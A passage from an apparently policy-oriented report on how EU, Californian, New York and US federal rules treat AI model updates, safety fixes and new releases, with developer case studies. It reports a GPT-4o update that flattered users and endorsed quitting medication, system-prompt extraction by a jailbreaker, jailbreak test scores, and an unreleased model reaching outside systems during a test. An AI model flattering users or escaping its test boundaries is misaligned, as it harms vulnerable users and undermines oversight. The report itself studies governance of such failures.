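Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer that signs up carries out a full risk assessment before release and gives the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report.

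After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training that changes the model's abilities, access to new tools, and more computing power for each answer. If the cause is a change the developer chose to make, it must finish the new assessment and report before offering the changed model. An update that meets this trigger needs the same kind of assessment as a new model, but the developer can reuse any earlier work that still holds, so assessing an update should take less effort than assessing a successor.

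A developer may have to assess a model again even if it leaves the model unchanged. A serious incident, a new way of using the model or a better testing method can each undermine the old justification. The developer must also update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an unchanged model therefore has to reopen its assessment whether or not it fixes the fault, so review gives it much less reason to do nothing than New Source Review gave the owner of a coal plant.

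The Code could still be clearer about safety fixes made by retraining. One of its example grounds for an update is a material change in the model's "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, which are what successful safety training changes. The sensible reading is that this example illustrates the general test, so a fix that only lowers risk does not undermine the justification. But a developer cannot be sure what retraining did until it has tested the model, as the chest X-ray experiment showed.

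### Models as safe as one already assessed

The Code has its own version of a predicate, the "safe reference model". If a developer's new model is "similarly safe or safer" by comparison for a given risk, the developer need not give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release, or publish a summary of its report.

A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the two must have no known difference that materially raises the risk. The developer can disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

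A reference model will usually have had the full assessment, but a model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve if there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risk is unacceptable. American device law has the same weakness, but it should matter less over time under the Code, because old models soon fall behind and a much more capable successor cannot count as similar to one of them.

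Minor gains can still add up, as small changes do in aircraft and medical AI software, because a successor that has completed its own assessment can become the reference for the next model. Samwald and colleagues limit the harm by requiring a full assessment of every new model, so accumulated gains would weaken outside scrutiny and publication but not the developer's own testing.

### California and New York

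California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. A developer can therefore turn an ordinary model into a frontier model by updating it with enough further training.

California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature used nearly the same words in its analysis of the bill. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, all frontier developers must publish the report, while some other duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

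New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost identical wording. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the developer must publish its report before or when it releases the new or substantially modified model. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

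Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's law defines "substantially modified". It could mean a certain amount of extra training, a certain gain on tests of dangerous abilities, or any change that makes the old report misleading. Lawmakers left the decision mostly to the largest developers, who must publish a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the framework must explain how the developer decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". California's law has the same requirement.

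A firm that writes its own change trigger has an incentive to set it high, but it has to publish the trigger, so customers and officials can see whether it is lax and whether the firm follows it. An American medical device maker's letters to file, by contrast, are not public.

Under both laws, a developer that leaves an old model alone needs no new transparency report, while one that substantially modifies it faces the same requirement as for a successor. The laws therefore follow the pattern in which doing nothing is easiest. But they give developers only a weak incentive to leave a model alone, because a developer can publish the report without waiting for anyone to read it. A developer making a safety fix might worry more about what the report reveals than about the work of producing it.

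Federal law may still override both acts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. Pillsbury (2026) reported a bipartisan draft bill in June that would temporarily override some of those rules.

### The federal government's voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 directed officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". It also directed them to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models before release.

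A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may wait longer, because this first release is limited to the partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider including the government access period in their release plans.

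An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Politico published that draft on 22 May, and the president delayed signing after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The signed order also rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing new models.

The order contains nothing about updates to a model already on sale. A version with greater hacking ability might cross the threshold, but the order does not make clear whether the developer should offer it for another review. It also includes no faster route for safety fixes. The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, and the resulting framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it fills these gaps. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline if review would delay an urgent fix, though it might not want to disappoint officials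 whose goodwill it needs.

### Changing the filters and leaving the model alone

Developers can often make a model safer without retraining it. They can add a filter, which is separate software that blocks dangerous requests or answers, or rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Either change may take much less time than retraining, and developers can undo it quickly.

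Under the EU's Code, versions with different safeguards count as the same model. The Model Report must include the system prompt, and the developer must keep a detailed description of its safeguards up to date for the AI Office. But changing a filter or prompt requires a new assessment only if it undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. Removing a filter could do that, but tightening one normally wouldn't, so the developer can release that kind of safety fix at once. The FDA's rules for moderate-risk devices are less favourable to safety fixes.

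It is unclear whether adding a filter counts as modifying a model in California and New York, because of the missing definition. A new filter leaves the trained model unchanged, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it has not modified the model. The same reasoning would let it weaken a filter without publishing a new report, even though the product might then be much more dangerous to users.

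| Rules | New model | Updated model | Model left alone | Only filters or instructions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Documents, copyright policy and training summary | Keep them current | Extra time until August 2027 if on sale before August 2025 | No separate trigger |
| EU Code, systemic risk | Full assessment and report before release | The same, if the change undermines the risk case | New report after some incidents, or every six months for top models, with exceptions | Update records; new report only if the risk case is undermined |
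| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Public transparency report | The same, if "substantially modified" | No new report | Unclear |
| June 2026 federal order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Not addressed | Nothing | Not addressed |

### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026 two leading developers made fixes to models under review. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable and later brought it back with new safeguards, which counted as an update because the model had already been on sale. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 before its general release, so any fix made during the delay became part of a new model.

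A developer that leaves a fault in a model on sale may lose a few customers, but one that has withdrawn the model earns nothing from it until the fix is ready. In an invented example, a fix costs 12 with review. If the model is still on sale and doing nothing costs 8, the firm leaves the fault alone. If the model has been withdrawn and doing nothing costs 30, the firm pays for the fix. A delayed release creates a similar incentive, because the developer loses sales every week.

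Anthropic's sequence also matches the one the EU's Code prescribes, in which a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. If the new safeguards were filters around an unchanged model, it is unclear whether the returned model would have counted as a "substantially modified version" in California. The June order has no procedure for putting a model back on sale.

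These episodes are evidence that developers will change their safeguards under pressure. They are weaker evidence that review improved the result, because nobody can observe what Anthropic and OpenAI would have done without it. Even without review, a developer that finds a serious fault may withdraw or delay the model under its own safety policy.

### The dispute over approval in advance

According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some Trump administration officials publicly compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI" before the order ruled out compulsory approval. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless interprets the order as a move towards evaluating models before release. The shorter window did not satisfy everyone in industry, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes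 an assessment that there was still a general fear of the voluntary system becoming mandatory.

Supporters of approval argue that some harms happen too fast to correct afterwards. A model that is very good at finding security holes could help attackers in the first days after release, and a month's warning would let hospitals and power grid operators patch their systems. Approval also gives officials the most influence when a developer most wants something from them, as Tesla's concessions before the EU vote suggest.

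Opponents reply that delay also does harm. The defenders of those hospitals and power grids want the better model as much as the attackers do, and rivals in other countries may not wait. The White House order itself describes "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. Carpenter also argues that the product is hard to define. A pill stays the same for years, but a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools and rewrite its instructions within a few weeks of release.

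The case for requiring approval is stronger for some releases than for others. In an invented example of a safety fix, a model on sale gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and a new filter would cut that to 100. If the filter is botched, the number rises to 3,000 a day for five days, until the developer notices and restores the old version. Over 30 days, releasing the filter at once leads to 3,000 dangerous answers if it works and 40,000 if it is botched. Waiting 30 days for approval leads to 30,000 either way. Waiting therefore leads to fewer dangerous answers on average only if more than about 73% of such fixes are botched, which is very unlikely.

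Speed makes sense for a fix because the existing fault does harm during review and the developer can reverse a mistake. With a new model that has dangerous new abilities and that anyone can download, users can keep using their current models during review, but the developer cannot take back copies after release. The case for approval is much stronger for such models, and a rule could require it for them while letting a developer install a filter on a model it hosts and tell the regulator the same day.

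## How AI developers release and fix their models

Developers updated and replaced their models for years before the EU and American rules took effect. No regulator reviewed either kind of change then, so the developers' record from that period is the baseline for judging whether the rules have changed their behavior.

### What changes, and who can see it

A developer can pre-train a new base model, continue training an existing one (post-training), or change only the system prompt or filters. Some of these changes are much easier to see than others.

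| Change | What a customer usually sees |
|---|---|
| New base model | A new name and a system card, the developer's public safety report |
| More post-training, sold as a dated version | A date in the version name, which business customers can select and keep until the developer retires it |
| More post-training under the old name | At most an entry in the release notes |
| New system prompt | Nothing, unless the developer publishes its prompts |
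| New filter | Different refusals, usually unexplained |

Chatbot users mostly are not told when the model changes. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each involved new post-training. The model does not learn from conversations between updates, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often a developer replaces it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

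### A count of announced updates

The Future Society, a think tank, analysed 143 changelogs (public notes listing changes to a product) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, it reports that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk and only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

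The first figure is based on the kind of update, not on measured danger. It includes wider distribution, and the think tank gives the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones as one example. Neither percentage matches a whole number of the 143 changelogs (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), so both were probably calculated from something else, such as the individual changes listed in the changelogs.

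There is better evidence that updates can matter as much as launches. Updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning.

The 4.8% figure for safety fixes is probably too low, because changelogs contain only what developers choose to announce. A developer may tighten a filter without mentioning it, or include safety training in a general update. Even if the true share is small, approval rules cannot be the reason, because the period studied ended before the EU's or California's duties began. Researchers could repeat the count for later years to see whether the share has changed.

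### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. CNN reported that when a user described giving up medication after a spiritual awakening, the model replied "I am so proud of you". ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One involved reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

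OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour, and in a trial with a small number of users. But some of the staff who test each new model by talking to it thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although its published standard for model behaviour discourages it. The company chose to rely on the test results over the testers' concerns and released the update.

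OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it rewrote the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders could not inspect the prompt change directly, but Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the rollback.

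The update received less scrutiny than a launch would. OpenAI publicly described its safety testing only for "big new launches". It tested for severe dangers and did red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) only on potential frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A full launch review might still have missed the fault. The tests for severe dangers check whether a model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI had no flattery test for launches either. A regulator relying on the same tests would probably have approved the update. The episode is therefore good evidence that updates got lighter treatment than launches, but weak evidence that a launch review would have caught the fault.

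OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model also shows how a badly written approval rule could do harm. OpenAI could restore the old version within days because it still had that version and ran the model on its own servers. If every change had needed approval, users would have kept getting the flattering model while officials reviewed an old version they had already approved. An approval rule should let developers return to an approved version at once.

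Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, test for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. One of its stated lessons was "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It kept at least part of the promise, since by GPT-5.1 its standard tests before release covered emotional reliance on the chatbot and conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, according to that model's safety document.

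### What triggers a full evaluation

Leading developers have also set their own rules, in voluntary safety policies, for when a changed model must be reassessed. Anthropic's rule has moved from a formula towards judgement. From October 2024, the company promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. This stopped a series of small updates from going unreviewed. Three updates that each raised effective compute by half would bring it to about 3.4 times the starting point, and a fourth would take it past fourfold.

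Anthropic originally set the interval between evaluations at three months. It lengthened the interval because the schedule led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The company had also finished one round three days late, according to its policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). A developer that finds its own trigger too burdensome can rewrite it, whereas a utility that disliked the trigger in New Source Review had to lobby or sue.

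Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its models on sale. Between reports, it must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model it has already published a risk analysis for. A safety fix would not normally meet that test. The regular reports should cover the combined effect of small updates within six months, but Anthropic alone decides which gains are significant.

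OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to measure certain dangerous abilities during each "covered deployment". Because OpenAI now releases models more often, it relies on automated tests that it can repeat easily, and occasionally checks them with deeper studies.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI uses the Code of Practice's trigger for updating its report. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run lighter tests to decide whether it needs to do more, which does not commit it to testing every update. The framework gives no separate criteria for deciding when a model has been "substantially modified", although Californian law requires large developers to explain how they decide this.

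Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's old formula. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The September 2025 version calls for a review of a model's safety case before an outside launch if the model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

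All of these triggers depend mainly on what a model can do or how much computing went into it, so a developer gains little under its own policy by choosing to call a release an update or a successor. But the policies mostly cover catastrophic risks, so a fault like flattery falls outside them. Developers can also easily weaken them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as retreating from earlier commitments, and gives them overall grades of C+, C and C. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but Anthropic's own changelog confirms that Anthropic has retreated.

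### Releases without a full safety report

In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, though the model beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly of programming. The same week, OpenAI published a full system card for o3 and o4-mini, its more advanced reasoning models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

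OpenAI had published reports for earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop, so GPT-4.1 departed from its practice. SplxAI, which sells AI security testing, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to get past safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, but OpenAI's own results were also mixed. VentureBeat reported that when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month after launch, it scored 0.96 on resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) but 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o mini.

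OpenAI published less documentation for GPT-4.1 than for a typical launch, even though it was a new product. OpenAI compared it with its best model, and a weaker model seemed to need less explanation. That reasoning would not be enough in the EU today for a model with systemic risk, because the developer's duties there apply even if it already has a better model.

Google gave a different reason in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It said the release was experimental, and it published the card about three weeks later. Many people were already using the model by then, so the "experimental" label had little to do with the risk.

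GPT-5.1 is a milder case. OpenAI documented it in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that updates the main safety scores. That seems a sensible way to save work when a model is close to its predecessor, provided the developer tests whether the two are close.

### Can any release decision be traced to regulation?

Regulation has changed what developers write down. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The EU's approaching fines also seem to have prompted the late training summary for GPT-5.2.

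Approval rules mostly don't explain what developers release and when. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report when no law required one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological or other weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

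OpenAI's recent decisions also follow its own rules. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. It said its safety framework was out of date and that it was writing a new one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company rates "Critical" for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards under its policy. The pause came 16 days after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, so fear of regulators may have contributed, but OpenAI did not cite it. Developers also changed safeguards under review when Claude Fable was withdrawn and GPT-5.6 was delayed, but neither case shows a choice between an update and a successor.

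The clearest case of a developer blaming regulation for a release decision came in July 2024, when Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". Meta was mainly concerned about data protection law. The decision was about where to release the models, and it gave Meta no reason to prefer a new model to an updated one.

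Several other motives can have effects that an observer could mistake for those of a rule. Competition makes speed valuable for both updates and successors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had once committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company now argues that a developer which pauses alone could leave the least careful firms setting the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder cites reports that OpenAI had also cut the time it spends on safety reviews, a change the company attributed partly to automation.

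Updating a model costs less than building a new one, because reusing the base model saves a lot of computing. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Customers often want a model left alone. The Future Society imagines a health start-up whose assistant begins to give dubious advice after a routine update to the model inside it. Firms worried about such changes will choose a fixed, dated version of a model and stay on it despite its faults. Some consumers also want to keep the model they have. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on launching GPT-5 in August 2025, paying users complained, and the company restored it for them within days. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has left a model unchanged because customers like it or to preserve a legacy exemption.

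Comparing models above and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk could distinguish between these motives better than any one episode can. Some of Mistral's smaller models, for example, fall below the threshold. If developers began to bundle or relabel updates after August 2025 for models above the threshold but not for those below it, the rules would be the most likely cause.

### Review in proportion to the change

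The Future Society proposes to match the level of review to the type of update. Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators and companies would encourage updates that improve safety. The think tank also wants clear thresholds, standard public documentation of every change, and monitoring of how updates affect a model's behaviour over time.

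A safety fix should not face the same hurdles as a large gain in ability, and the think tank's scheme resembles the FDA's tiers for changes to drugs. But the GPT-4o update, which the think tank uses to show the need for oversight, might have received only light review under that scheme. OpenAI thought it was making a subtle improvement in personality and helpfulness. The think tank concedes that defining and measuring changes correctly is the hard part.

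The top category may also be too broad. If 61.1% of the 143 updates had needed a comprehensive assessment, the five developers would have carried out about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one per developer per month. Anthropic found that even one every three months made its evaluations worse. Developers would respond by saving up changes and releasing them together, which would make faults harder to trace. OpenAI combined several changes in the April update and afterwards could say only that each may have contributed to the fault.

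A developer could reduce the cost of assessing updates by using quick tests to decide which ones need a full assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes 30 updates a year, and that a set of quick tests costs 1 unit and a full assessment costs 20. Testing all 30 quickly and fully assessing the five that show a material change would cost 130 units. Fully assessing the 18 or so that fall into the think tank's top category would cost 360, and the other 12 might get no tests. Sorting updates this way works only if the quick tests catch the problems, and the flattering version of GPT-4o passed the tests it was given. Developers would still need to release updates gradually, watch how people use them and keep the old version ready.

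Encouraging safety updates creates a smaller problem, because developers decide which updates to call safety updates. A firm could describe a mixed update as a safety fix, and a real fix can damage something else, as retraining did in the chest X-ray models. Regulators could let developers install these fixes at once and report them the same day, as with new filters, but also ask for the test results.

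A longer-term objection is that future models may not have separate updates to classify. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users after release. Some users, many with legitimate reasons, push back when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. Because no one has released a new version, a rule triggered by new versions never applies. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the one that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it drifts further. That would work much like a change control plan, except that the developer would be setting limits on changes it had not chosen. In January 2026 the initiative thought that leading models were still a long way from learning like this at scale, and that nobody had yet worked out how to set such limits.
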